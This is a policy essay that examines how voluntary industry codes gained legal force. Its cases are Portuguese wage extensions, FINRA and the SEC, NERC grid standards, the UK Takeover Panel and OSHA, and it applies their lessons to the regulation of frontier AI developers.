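The best-known evidence on extension comes from Portugal, where a new government took office on 21 June 2011 and immediately stopped issuing extensions. Because approval took about six months, the decision also affected agreements that employers and unions had signed months earlier, when they could not have expected it. The state had extended every agreement from before 24 January, but it extended none of those from 1 March to 20 June within the following year.

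Hijzen and Martins used a regression discontinuity design to compare employment on either side of the 1 March cutoff. This method assumes that agreements just before and just after the cutoff differ little except in how the policy treated them. Using 31 agreements, they estimated that extension lowered employment growth between October 2010 and October 2011 by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points.

The loss seems to have fallen mainly on firms outside the employers' associations. In one of the paper's preferred estimates, which allows for earlier trends, extension reduced growth by about 12 points at those firms and about 5 at member firms. Without that allowance, however, the same method gives a larger loss for members. Some of the overall estimates are not statistically significant, and the two groups of agreements differed in firm size and exports. Portugal was also in a deep recession, when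 a compulsory pay rise does unusual damage. Martins discloses that he was a government minister from 2011 to 2013 and helped design the policy that the paper evaluates.

Back pay explains part of the harm. With no delay between an agreement and its extension, the loss among outsiders would have been about 40% smaller by one estimate and would have disappeared by another. Both estimates assume that each extra day of delay does the same damage. A government can avoid back pay by making extension orders apply only to the future, as Portugal did in 2012.

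An earlier study by Martins, summarized in his later paper with Hijzen, found a smaller effect. It used differences in the timing of Portuguese extensions between 2008 and 2011 to compare sectors before and after an order. Employment in a sector fell by about 2% over the four months after an extension, mainly in smaller firms.

In South Africa, bargaining councils of employers and unions negotiate agreements for particular industries and districts, and the government can extend them to everyone in that industry and district. Magruder (2012), in *High Unemployment Yet Few Small Firms*, compared places on either side of district boundaries and found that the agreements reduced employment in an industry by 8% to 13%, mostly in small firms. His data covered furniture manufacturing, construction, retail, and hotels and restaurants from 2000 to 2003. Magruder also tried a purely geographical comparison,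 which gave losses of 10% to 23% overall and 26% to 37% for small firms, but he considered these estimates less stable.

Bassier (2021), in *The impact of centralized bargaining on spillovers and the wage structure*, doubts parts of Magruder's result. He points out that Magruder's surveys recorded where workers lived, not where their employers were, and that the councils chose their own boundaries. Using tax records from 2008 to 2018, he found no overall fall in firm size after large negotiated pay rises, although low-wage firms shrank while higher-wage firms stayed the same size or grew. The two economists disagree more about how many jobs are lost in total than about which firms lose them.

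### Does extension protect incumbents?

Critics of extension say that established firms use it to disadvantage smaller rivals. In Magruder's model, large unionized firms already pay more than their competitors, so a common wage raises the small firms' costs and can even lower the large firms' own. Haucap and colleagues argued in 2001 that employers' associations can use extension to raise the labour costs of firms that have not yet entered the market. The Portuguese and South African results are broadly consistent with the critics' claim, though neither proves that incumbents intended the harm.

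The usual reply is that thresholds and exemptions limit such harm. There is some support for this from the Netherlands, where Hijzen and Martins report that a study by Hartog and colleagues found little effect from extensions. They suggest that strict representativeness criteria may explain the result, but their own data from Portugal do not confirm this. Outsiders there fared no better under agreements that covered more of the sector, although very few agreements covered more than half of it. The Netherlands also reviews the public interest and differs from Portugal in many other ways.

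A threshold alone is therefore weak protection, especially in an industry as concentrated as frontier AI. The four signatories in the example pass a two-thirds test, but they could still write rules that suit only companies of their size. Exemptions are more promising. An order could accept any method that achieves the same level of safety, so a small developer with an unusual design would not have to copy a large company's procedures. The developer should have to prove that its method is as safe to the regulator, not to its competitors, who would have an interest in rejecting it.

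The wage studies are a better guide to who bears the cost of an order than to how large that cost would be for AI. A wage rise costs a firm more the more people it employs, whereas much of the cost of safety testing is the same whatever the firm's size. If testing a model costs $20 million, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. A safety code could therefore favour large firms even more than a wage agreement does.

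The benefits are different too. The labour studies measured jobs, and losing jobs is plainly harmful. But if an AI code stops a company from releasing a model that would help someone make a biological weapon, preventing that output is the purpose of the rule. Wage studies cannot show how often that would happen, or whether the extended rules would make accidents rarer.

Exempting small firms is also riskier in AI than in packaging. It makes sense to exempt a Dutch company with little packaging because it creates little waste, but an AI developer with few staff and low revenue may still have a very dangerous model. Whether a developer is exempt should depend on what its models can do, with training compute as a rough first filter.

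Finally, an extension order carries over an agreement's weaknesses. If a government extended the Seoul commitments as they stand, DeepSeek would have to publish a framework, but it could set its own danger thresholds and judge its own tests. Developers can also revise their policies faster than Portugal used to process an extension, so an order could bind outsiders to a version that the signatories had already replaced.

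## How do self-regulatory organizations like FINRA bind a whole industry?

The law ties every firm to a self-regulatory organization rather than to a fixed text, so the organization can keep its rules up to date in a way that an extension order cannot. FINRA, the American stockbrokers' organization, dates from 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. For more than forty years dealers could choose whether to join NASD, so its history allows a comparison of voluntary membership, direct government regulation of non-members, and compulsory membership.

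### Why most dealers joined voluntarily

By the 1930s the stock exchanges governed their own members, but no similar body covered dealers who traded "over the counter", directly with customers and with one another. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, and an investment bankers' group promoted a law to create one. The Maloney Act, the U.S. Congress' *Public, No. 719* (1938), allowed an association of dealers to register with the SEC if it admitted nearly any dealer without a serious disciplinary record, represented its members fairly, shared its costs equitably among them and punished those who broke its rules. The association could not fix prices or commissions. According to the SEC Historical Society, NASD was the only association to register until 2001.

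Nobody had to join NASD, but the act gave dealers a strong commercial reason to do so. It let an association forbid its members to give non-member dealers better terms than they gave the public, and NASD adopted such a rule. If members sell a share to one another for $9.80 and to the public for $10, a member can resell it to the public and keep the 20 cents. A non-member has to pay $10, so it makes nothing unless it finds a customer willing to pay more.

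Without a statute, this rule would have carried a serious antitrust risk. The Fashion Originators' Guild had no such statute behind its own rules and lost an antitrust case in 1941. But a clause in the Maloney Act gave the Act priority over any conflicting federal law already in force. The SEC Historical Society calls the result "government-sanctioned cartelization" and counts it among the chief benefits of joining.

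The incentive worked on most of the industry. Jennings (1964), in *Self-Regulation in the Securities Industry*, reports that 4,771 (83%) of the 5,724 firms registered with the SEC belonged to NASD at the end of 1962. The firms that stayed out included large sellers of mutual funds and of shares in real estate syndicates. They sold directly to the public and rarely needed to buy from other dealers, so they could do without the members' prices.

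A similar incentive for AI might be to reserve cheap computing power for developers that join a safety body. It would probably have the same weakness, because a developer with its own data centres could ignore it.

### When the SEC regulated the outsiders itself

In 1963 the SEC finished a large investigation of the securities markets, known as the Special Study, which showed that nobody was examining the dealers outside NASD. The SEC asked Congress to make membership compulsory, and the Senate passed a bill that would have done so. But the final law, in 1964, let dealers choose between joining NASD and having the SEC regulate them directly.

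Shad (1983), then the SEC's chairman, told Congress that some firms connected to insurance companies chose direct regulation partly because they believed that traditional brokers dominated NASD and would not understand their needs. Their fear was reasonable, since joining NASD would have put them under their competitors' authority. Direct regulation addressed it without leaving them unregulated.

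The SEC spent much of 1965 working out how to copy NASD's system and began examining non-members in 1966. Officials later named the programme SECO, for "SEC Only". According to Shad, SECO firms faced basically the same requirements and charges as NASD members. A firm could therefore choose its regulator, but it could not avoid regulation by staying out of NASD.

The programme had some merits. The SEC Historical Society's *The Office of Compliance Inspections and Examinations (OCIE)* quotes a former examiner who learned how the industry worked from these inspections, which tended to be thorough and to involve small firms. But Congress never gave the SEC enough staff. When the stock market fell in 1969 and complaints about brokers tripled, the SEC's New York office had ten examiners to cover 2,000 member firms and review 1,700 reports from SECO firms. Some regional offices adopted an unofficial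 rule of concentrating on SECO firms and on cases where they already suspected wrongdoing, which left few people to monitor everyone else.

By 1983 only 12% of eligible firms used the SECO option. Shad told Congress that the SEC was spending scarce resources duplicating NASD's work, and that its costs would rise further if it wanted to treat SECO firms and NASD members equally. He added that insurers' old fears had faded, since NASD now included most of the insurance companies that sold mutual funds.

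Many firms joined NASD before Congress required them to. NASD offered to waive its joining fees and most of its entrance exams for SECO firms, and the three largest decided to switch. Their switch alone cut the number of people under SECO from about 18,000 to about 3,000. The firms may have joined because of the waivers, because they expected Congress to compel them, or both.

In June 1983 Congress ended the option through *Public Law 98-38* (1983), which took effect six months later. The SEC (1984) reported that the change brought 600 firms under NASD's authority.

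The history of SECO does not prove that direct regulation failed, although it is often taken as proof. Most of the evidence comes from the SEC, which wanted to be rid of the programme, and Shad's testimony does not compare fraud or customer losses at SECO and NASD firms. The gain in efficiency is also hard to measure. The SEC carried out 389 broker-dealer examinations in the fiscal year after the law passed, up from 324, but the number had risen by even more the year before. SECO does show that a government can offer firms a public alternative to joining an industry body, if it pays for a second set of examiners. That might be cheaper in AI, where there are far fewer firms to examine, although each examination would be much harder.

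### From registration to appeal

Today an American brokerage meets the system at seven points:

1. **Registration.** The firm registers with the SEC.
2. **Membership.** Under the 1983 law, it may not trade most securities unless it joins a registered association or trades only on an exchange to which it belongs. The SEC can exempt a firm or a whole class of firms. In practice, nearly every brokerage that serves the public has to join FINRA.
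3. **Rules.** FINRA drafts a rule and files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and decides whether to approve it. Some routine changes, such as fees, can take effect on filing.
4. **Examination.** FINRA's staff inspect the firm's records and can demand documents and testimony. The SEC checks their work by re-examining some of the same firms.
5. **Discipline.** If staff find a violation, the firm can settle or contest the charge before a hearing panel, which normally consists of one professional hearing officer and two people from the industry.
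6. **Appeal.** The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.
7. **Funding.** Member firms pay for FINRA through fees, so it does not depend on Congress for money.

The SEC had less control at first. Under the Maloney Act, a new NASD rule took effect thirty days after filing unless the SEC rejected it. The SEC could strike down any rule, but could rewrite only those on a few organizational matters, such as how the association chose its officers. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept "behind the door". Jennings called the SEC "a rather tame watchdog", finding that it had used its power to alter a stock exchange's rules only once in thirty years.

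In 1975, after self-regulation had repeatedly fallen short, Congress strengthened the SEC's power over the self-regulatory organizations it supervises. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the SEC can now "abrogate, add to, and delete from" their rules, though it rarely edits them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the change as the gradual "federalization" of self-regulation.

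FINRA's Rule 2165 shows how a proposal becomes binding. In October 2015 FINRA asked for comments on a rule that would let a brokerage temporarily hold a payment from an older customer's account if it suspected that someone was exploiting the customer. FINRA revised the draft and filed it with the SEC a year later. The SEC approved it in February 2017, and it took effect in February 2018. The rule was fairly uncontroversial, but it still took 28 months to go from the request for comments to taking effect, far longer than Anthropic goes between revisions of its own policy. A private body may write rules faster than an agency, but public comment and government approval reduce that advantage.

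The disciplinary process can take much longer. In 2006 John Saad, who worked for a brokerage in Atlanta, claimed expenses for a business trip he had not taken and for a mobile phone he had bought for someone at another company. FINRA barred him from the industry for violating "just and equitable principles of trade", a phrase that goes back to the Maloney Act. FINRA's appeals council and the SEC upheld the bar. In *Saad v. SEC* (2013), the federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back because the SEC had overlooked factors in his favour. The court sent it back again in 2017 on a narrower point and upheld the bar in 2020, fourteen years after the false claims.

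The penalty in that case ended a career, although no customer lost money. In 2024, in litigation brought by Alpine Securities, a court objected that a FINRA expulsion could take effect before the SEC had reviewed its merits. FINRA has since changed its rules on expulsion.

An AI developer might not be able to wait years for a ruling on appeal, because its model could be obsolete by then. But if the model stayed on the market during the appeal, any harm might happen before the ruling. The Maloney Act suspended every penalty as soon as a member appealed to the SEC, which is tolerable for a small fine but risky for an order to withdraw a dangerous model.

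### How grid standards became binding

The American electricity industry reached compulsory rules by a different route. Utilities founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after a blackout showed how easily one failure could spread. NERC published standards for keeping the grid stable but could not punish a utility that ignored them.

On 14 August 2003, a failure that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint task force of the two governments reported in 2004 that overgrown trees had brought down power lines and that the local utility, FirstEnergy, had violated several of NERC's voluntary standards, for example by not warning neighbouring systems that it was in trouble. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties for violations.

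Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards for the power grid in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) as the official standard-setter in 2006. In March 2007, FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted (Order No. 693), and they became binding that June. A violation could cost a company up to $1 million a day, a limit that has since risen with inflation.

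FERC thought 56 of the 83 approved standards needed improvement, but it had to direct NERC to revise them because the law did not let FERC write the changes itself.

| | Securities | Electric grid |
|---|---|---|
| Private body and supervisor | FINRA, under the SEC | NERC, under FERC |
| Who must obey | Brokerages, which must become members | Users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid, whether or not they are members |
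| What the supervisor can do about a bad rule | Reject, delete or rewrite it | Return it, or order a new proposal |
| What it can do about a missing rule | Write one | Order NERC to propose one |
| Who pays | Member firms | Electricity users, mostly through their utilities |

The second row matters for any industry where some companies refuse to join. Thomas lists compulsory membership as a key feature of self-regulatory organizations, but under the grid law, a utility that refuses to join NERC still has to follow its standards. A government could therefore bind an AI developer, such as a foreign company, to an AI body's rules without giving the developer a vote.

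A regulator can get a standard quickly by ordering one. After gunmen damaged a California electricity substation in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for physical security. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard in November 2014, about eight months after the order. But Thomas points out that FERC cannot impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate. He would give an AI supervisor both FERC's power to request a rule and the SEC's power to write one.

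The evidence on compliance is mixed. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million in 2009 over a 2008 blackout, and in 2019 NERC fined a company, identified in news reports as Duke Energy, $10 million for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards. That fine averages less than $80,000 per violation, which may not deter a very large utility, and the number of violations suggests that the company did not reliably comply even with binding standards. The United States had no cascading blackout on the scale of 2003 in the fifteen years after the standards took effect, but such events are so rare that this alone is weak evidence that the standards prevented one.

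In February 2011 cold weather disabled many power plants in Texas, and staff at FERC and NERC recommended better preparation for winter. NERC issued voluntary guidance but no binding standard. In February 2021, 1,045 generating units across Texas and neighbouring states failed or had to cut their output in another cold spell, and more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. FERC approved binding standards for cold weather that August, although it could have ordered one at any time in the previous ten years.

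A law that makes an industry's standards compulsory does not ensure that the industry writes the standards it most needs. Utilities and other interested parties vote on NERC's proposed standards, and approval normally takes a two-thirds majority. An expensive standard may therefore be hard to pass until an accident shows why it is needed, unless the supervisor insists on it.

### Do the members control their regulator?

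Critics of self-regulation worry about capture, which happens when a regulator serves the firms it oversees rather than the public. A captured industry body may treat its members too gently, or it may write strict rules that keep new competitors out.

NASD tried something close to the second in 1942, when it adopted a minimum capital requirement to exclude less reputable firms. The SEC disallowed the rule because the Maloney Act required NASD to be open to the whole industry. In 1945 the SEC also decided that NASD had no authority to enforce agreements on minimum prices. Both decisions are evidence that a supervisor can stop an industry body from protecting its incumbents. The capital rule also shows why such capture is hard to identify, since a firm with more capital is less likely to fail and lose its customers' money. An AI security standard that only the largest developers could afford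 would raise the same difficulty.

There is more evidence that self-regulatory organizations treated their members gently. For NASD's first two decades, unpaid committees of dealers ran much of its work. By 1947 it had enough staff to examine a third of its members' main offices each year, but it did not have full-time examiners in every district until 1962. According to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission Oversight of Self Regulation* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, the SEC's later checks found hundreds of violations that self-regulatory organizations had missed. In fiscal 1983 the SEC discovered that one had overlooked a fraud of about $40 million at a single firm.

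An honest examiner can be overworked or make mistakes, so missed violations do not prove capture. A scandal on the Nasdaq stock market, which NASD owned, is stronger evidence. Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), by the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that dealers almost never used odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between the buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at the customers' expense, and suggested that the dealers were colluding. In 1996 the SEC censured NASD for failing to police them properly. CFO magazine reports that the SEC's chairman also had NASD's board overhauled.

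FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with an industry member. The industry governors cannot pass a rule on their own, but they need only a few public governors to join them. The public governors may not understand the rules well enough to challenge them, and people from the industry still usually fill two of the three seats on a disciplinary panel.

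FINRA does not seem popular with those it regulates. In an undated survey of 363 readers under its authority, InvestmentNews' *Finra* found that 48% thought it did a poor job of regulating brokers, while 29% thought it did a good one. About 61% said the SEC supervised it inadequately. Readers who answer a trade magazine's survey may be unusually dissatisfied. Unpopularity with members also doesn't prove that FINRA is independent of the industry, since a small brokerage may complain because it thinks large ones have too much influence.

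Some critics want to abolish self-regulatory organizations. An article summarized in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) called them an "administrative state inside the administrative state", with powers that belong to the government. The Cato Institute argues that the more power a private regulator has to shut firms down, the more supervision it needs, and that this supervision brings back the delays self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Cato would leave testing and technical standards to several specialized private bodies and let federal agencies decide penalties and whether a developer may release a model.

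Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same advantages by funding it through a levy on the industry and letting it pay engineers about $1 million a year. He considers this unrealistic because Congress has never given a direct regulator such freedom, but has repeatedly given it to self-regulatory organizations. SECO is some evidence for his view, since Congress told the SEC to regulate the outsiders and then kept it short of examiners. But his argument depends on how Congress behaves, and would be much weaker if Congress agreed to fund an AI regulator properly.

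Capture could also be a bigger danger in AI than it has been on Wall Street. FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, many with conflicting interests, so a rule that favours one group is likely to meet opposition from another. An AI body might start with five or six members. If they all wanted a weak testing standard, the public governors would have to find independent engineers to tell them what was wrong with it.

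## How did the UK's voluntary takeover code gain legal force?

FINRA's power over a brokerage rests on a federal statute and compulsory membership. The UK's Panel on Takeovers and Mergers had neither for its first 38 years, but it could still exclude a bidder from the market, even if the bidder had never agreed to its rules.

The Takeover Panel writes and enforces the City Code on Takeovers and Mergers, now usually called the Takeover Code. The code applies when someone tries to gain control of a company, usually by buying its shares. According to the Panel, the code's main purpose is to ensure that shareholders are treated fairly and can decide for themselves whether to accept an offer. Under one especially important rule, anyone who acquires shares carrying 30% or more of the votes, counting those of any allies, must offer to buy out all the other shareholders. Without this rule, a bidder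 could pay a few large shareholders a high price for control and leave the small ones stuck in a company the bidder now runs.

In British takeovers of the 1950s and 1960s, some bidders bought shares privately from favoured investors on better terms than they offered the public, and some directors issued new shares to friends to block a bid. The financial firms of the City of London wanted to avoid legislation, so in 1968 their main associations, encouraged by the Bank of England, published the code and set up the Panel to apply it.

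At first the Panel could do little more than criticize. In the summer of 1968 it found that two leading City firms had broken the code while helping an American company buy shares in Gallaher, a tobacco manufacturer. The firms disputed the finding and suffered no penalty.

### How the Panel reached bidders who had agreed to nothing

In April 1969 the Panel announced that other institutions would punish offenders on its behalf. The Takeover Panel's *The City Code on Take-overs and Mergers* (1969) sets out the main arrangements:

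- The Stock Exchange would accept the Panel's findings as proof of a breach, and could then censure, suspend or expel the member responsible.
- The Issuing Houses Association, which represented the banks that managed takeover bids, would be able to suspend or expel a bank. The Panel admitted that an expelled bank could legally stay in business.
- The Board of Trade, a government department, would promptly consider the Panel's reports on licensed securities dealers. It could revoke a dealer's licence, which would normally end the dealer's business.

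These penalties applied to banks and brokers, but they also gave the Panel influence over bidders. Under a 1958 law against investment fraud, a bidder could not send an offer to shareholders unless it used an authorized dealer or obtained the government's permission. In 1983 the Department of Trade and Industry said it would give permission for bids covered by the code only in exceptional cases. Even a foreign company unfamiliar with the Panel therefore needed a London adviser, and an adviser that helped it break the code risked penalties far greater than the loss of one fee.

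British government departments helped to organize this refusal to deal. American firms that organized one would have faced the antitrust problems that defeated the Fashion Originators' Guild. The code was voluntary in that no statute required anyone to obey it, but a bidder who wanted to use the London market had little choice.

### Datafin and judicial restraint

Under this system, bidders had little legal protection if the Panel treated them unfairly, because they had no contract with it and no statute limited its powers. The courts faced the problem in November 1986, when Norton Opax and Datafin were competing to buy McCorquodale, a printing company.

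Datafin's final offer was 315p a share. The Kuwait Investment Office then bought about 2.4 million shares at 315.5p and committed them to Norton Opax, which ended up with 50.2% of the company. The Office stood to earn about £350,000 in underwriting fees if Norton Opax's bid succeeded, but only £35,000 if it failed. Datafin complained that the Office and Norton Opax were secretly working together. If so, Norton Opax's side had paid one shareholder more than it was offering the rest. The Panel found no such agreement, and Datafin went to court.

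In *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that it could review the Panel's decisions. Sir John Donaldson, who gave the leading judgment, wrote that the Panel operated "without visible means of legal support" but had plenty of invisible support. It performed a public duty, and the government's licensing powers ultimately backed it. He distinguished people who choose to follow principles from a group that uses its "collective power to force themselves and others to comply", and put the Panel in the second category.

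But Donaldson also said that courts should rarely interfere while a bid was in progress. He said everyone should treat the Panel's decision as binding until a court set it aside, even if an application for review was pending. If the Panel had made a mistake, a court would normally say so afterwards, so that the Panel would not repeat it. This made litigation much less useful for delaying a rival's bid, but it also meant that a bidder with a good case might win in court only after someone else had bought the target company. Datafin's own case was not a good one. The Court of Appeal started hearing it on the day it arrived and dismissed it within a week.

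### Why Parliament gave the code legal force

The UK's voluntary takeover code gained legal force because of an EU directive, not because the code had failed. The EU adopted its Takeovers Directive on 21 April 2004 and gave member states until 20 May 2006 to implement it. Each state had to designate a supervisory authority and give the directive's minimum rules a legal basis.

The Takeover Panel's main worry was that a statute would bring lawsuits. In *The Implementation of the Takeovers Directive* (2005), it asked to keep its independence and control over its own procedures, and to "minimise the risk of tactical litigation during bids". It was satisfied with the government's bill and predicted that the practical effect would be small.

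Parliament did not finish the bill in time, so the *Takeovers Directive (Interim Implementation) Regulations 2006* gave the code its first statutory basis on the day of the deadline. Part 28 of the *Companies Act 2006* then replaced the regulations, and the Panel's rule-making power under Part 28 came fully into force in April 2007.

| Power | Before the statute | Under Part 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-making | The Panel wrote a code that disclaimed the force of law. | The Panel makes legally binding rules. Some must cover principles set by the Act, and others are optional. |
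| Rulings | They mattered because other institutions acted on them. | They bind the parties, subject to review and appeal. The Panel can also order someone to stop a breach. |
| Demands for information | The Panel relied on cooperation and on help from other bodies. | The Panel can demand documents and information in writing, except legally privileged material. |
| Sanctions | The Panel could reprimand or censure offenders and refer them to other bodies. | It keeps these sanctions and can add new kinds if it first publishes a policy on their use. |
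| Compensation | It had no formal power to order payment. | It can order compensation when someone breaks a rule that required them to pay money. |
| Court enforcement | It could not ask a court to enforce a ruling. | It can ask a court to order compliance. |

The Act also made it a crime, punishable by a fine, to publish certain takeover documents knowing that they break the rules, or not caring whether they do.

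The Panel kept a great deal of autonomy. No minister or agency has to approve its rules, whereas FINRA must send its proposed rules to the SEC. The Panel can still waive a rule in a particular case if it gives reasons. The Act does require some separation of powers, since people who have served on the committee that writes the rules may not sit on the one that hears disputes. Parties can appeal the hearing committee's decisions to an independent tribunal, the Takeover Appeal Board.

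Parliament also gave the Panel much of the protection from lawsuits it had wanted. Only the Panel can ask a court for an order to prevent or stop a breach of the code, and a rival bidder cannot sue for damages for breach of statutory duty. Breaking the code does not invalidate a completed deal. The *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* add that judicial review remains available on the same limited terms as in Datafin.

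The Panel decides, within limits, which companies the code covers. Before 3 February 2025, these included UK public companies whose shares did not trade on any market, and some private companies whose shares had traded in the previous ten years. Since then, the code has applied only to companies registered in the UK, the Channel Islands or the Isle of Man whose shares or other securities trade on a UK market or did so in the previous two years. Companies that the change removes remain covered until February 2027. The Panel made the change after a public consultation and did not need a new act of Parliament.

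### The Panel takes David King to court

In 2017 the Panel asked a court to enforce one of its rulings for the first time, after a dispute over Rangers, the Glasgow football club. David King, a businessman based in South Africa, wanted to take control of the club's parent company. At the end of 2014 he and three other investors bought shares in it at 20p each from several institutions. One of the three, George Letham, reminded King by email on 31 December that they would have to make an offer for the whole company if they reached 30% of the shares. King went ahead, and by 2 January 2015 the group held 34.05%.

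According to the Takeover Panel's *Ruling of the Hearings Committee* (2019), King told the Panel's staff a week later that he and Letham had not discussed their purchases in advance. He said he had deleted his emails and could not recover them, but his stockbroker produced copies that disproved his account. In June 2016 the staff ruled that he must offer the remaining shareholders 20p a share, an offer that Scottish Financial News' *Judges publish reasons for rejecting Rangers chairman's appeal against court order* values at £11 million.

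King lost two appeals within the Panel's system and ignored a deadline of 12 April 2017. The Panel then used its power under section 955 of the Companies Act to go to the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court. The legal article *Goldilocks (Control) and the Three Bears* reports doubts that the Panel would ever use this power, because doing so would expose its decisions to judicial scrutiny.

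King argued that independent trustees controlled the money and that he could not make them pay. In December 2017 the court rejected this defence and ordered him to make the offer. Its appeal judges upheld the order on 28 February 2018. They held that a court may refuse to enforce the Panel's ruling, but they generally deferred to the Panel (University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, 2018).

A month later, a company owned by a King family trust announced an offer. King still failed to arrange the required guarantee that the cash was available, so the Panel began contempt of court proceedings in April. He promised to comply while giving evidence in November, and the full offer appeared on 25 January 2019, just over four years after the purchases. The offer needed to bring the group's holding above 50% but brought it to only 47.12%, so it lapsed without anyone selling their shares.

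The Panel's disciplinary committee found no clear evidence that the delay had seriously harmed shareholders, partly because Rangers shares seem to have traded well above 20p for most of the period. But the delay shows that the old methods had little force against someone like King, who already had his shares, did not need the City's help to keep them, lived abroad and had no assets in the UK. He found the money quickly after the appeal judges ruled against him, and completed the offer only when he faced punishment for contempt.

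### Who has received the cold shoulder?

In October 2019 the Panel also "cold-shouldered" King for four years. Its disciplinary committee imposes this sanction by declaring that someone is unlikely to comply with the code. A rule of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, then forbids those firms to act for that person in any transaction under the code (FCA, 2024). The sanction therefore depends on the advisers' fear of their own regulator, not on the offender's cooperation.

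The Panel has rarely used it. Burges Salmon's *Takeover Code* (2017) counts two cases before 2017, which involved four people according to One Essex Court, a set of barristers' chambers.

| Ruling published | People | Length | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cases before 2017 | 4 | The Panel set a fixed term in only one case | Not covered by the later rulings |
| January 2017 | 2 | 6 years and 2 years | Repeatedly lying to the Panel's staff |
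| October 2019 | 1 (David King) | 4 years | Refusing to make a mandatory offer and misleading the staff |
| July 2024 | 10 | 1 to 5 years | Conduct connected with share purchases in MWB Group Holdings |

That makes seventeen people in five cases by July 2024. The number may be small because the threat deters people, or because the Panel seldom catches serious offenders or usually settles for public criticism. In the 2024 case the Panel also ordered compensation, and PLC Magazine's *Takeover Panel sanctions* (2024) reports that the order survived an appeal.

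Exclusion from future takeovers has little effect on someone who does not plan any. King offered to stay out of transactions under the code, but he objected to being cold-shouldered. He may have cared more about the disgrace than about losing access to advisers.

### Would this work for AI developers?

Before the code had legal force, it relied on a small group of firms that dealt with one another constantly. A bidder might attempt only one takeover, but a City bank advised on many and needed the Panel to trust it the next time. Donaldson wrote that the City had prided itself on being a "village community" that could regulate itself through professional opinion. Frontier AI is also a small field, and its leading companies release new models every few months, so a developer has to consider how others will treat it after a breach. But the City's repeat players were mostly advisers, who could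 lose future business by helping one client cheat, whereas in AI the repeat players are the developers, who keep the profits from their own shortcuts.

AI also lacks a profession that every developer must use. Cloud providers come closest, but they have no leverage over a company with its own data centres. The largest providers also compete with their own customers.

A government could create such a profession, much as the 1958 law helped to make licensed dealers indispensable. It could require developers to get a safety report from a licensed testing firm before releasing a frontier model, and revoke the licence of any firm that helped a developer evade the code. This would bind outsiders without making them members, as the American grid standards do. The weakness is that a testing firm with only six potential clients might fear losing one of them more than it feared the regulator, whereas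 a City bank could turn away a dishonest bidder and find another client. Paying the testers from a common levy and letting the regulator assign them would reduce this problem.

The Panel's speed would be harder for an AI body to copy. In 1969 the Panel promised rulings as promptly as the takeover business needed, and it could often give them because many disputes concerned prices, dates and shareholdings. But it took 17 months to rule on whether King and his allies had acted together. An AI body could quickly decide whether a developer had run a promised test or reported an accident on time, but it would need longer to decide whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, because experts may disagree about what the test results mean.

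The Panel also gets help from people who want to catch rule-breakers. Datafin had a strong reason to study Norton Opax's share purchases and complain about them. An AI company may be just as eager to report a rival, but neither it nor the public can see the rival's internal tests. An AI body would therefore need the power to demand documents as soon as it was set up, whereas the Panel worked for decades without a statutory power to do so.

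If judges showed the same restraint as in Datafin, an order to hold back a model would stay in force during an appeal. But if the order was mistaken, the developer could lose its lead, and a ruling in its favour a year later would not restore it. The case for restraint is therefore stronger when the order imposes a short delay than when it imposes an indefinite ban.

Court enforcement would still depend on what the developer had to lose in the country. King lived in South Africa, but he chaired a Scottish football club, which made a Scottish court difficult to ignore. A foreign developer with no staff, property or paying customers in Britain would have much less reason to obey a British court.

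## What happened when other voluntary standards became mandatory?

The Takeover Panel expected little to change when its code gained legal force. Other voluntary standards have made the transition to law less smoothly, especially where officials copied them in bulk.

### A month to adopt, seven years to prune

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates safety in American workplaces. Before the 1970 act that created it, private bodies such as the American National Standards Institute and the National Fire Protection Association published "consensus standards" that employers could follow voluntarily. Bill Brogan, an early OSHA employee, recalls in EHS Today's *Seven Decades of Safety* that industry had called federal rules unnecessary because businesses already followed these standards. Congress responded by letting OSHA turn the standards into law.

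For two years from 28 April 1971, Section 6(a) of the act let the labor secretary make any national consensus standard binding without public notice or comment, according to OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' challenges to OSHA's citations. OSHA published its first batch on 29 May 1971, a month after the act took effect. But it had to use the slower procedure in Section 6(b) to change or revoke a standard, so bad rules were much harder to remove than to adopt.

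Some of the rules had little to do with safety. The most ridiculed was an ANSI standard from the 1920s about split-front toilet seats. Trade associations had drawn up many of the codes, but Resources' *Workplace hazards OSHA's new look* observes that business critics made them a central target once they were compulsory. A pointless provision does little harm in a voluntary code because sensible firms ignore it, but once it is law, inspectors can cite firms for doing so.

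The US Department of Labor's *Eula Bingham Administration, 1977-1981* recounts that by 1977, three of President Carter's advisers were calling OSHA "the leading national symbol of over regulation". Bingham, who took over the agency that year, told inspectors to ignore violations unrelated to safety or health while her staff reviewed more than a thousand consensus standards. Marshall's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (1981), a summary from his last days as labor secretary, reports that the agency eliminated 928 provisions in 1978. They made up about 10% of the words in its standards.

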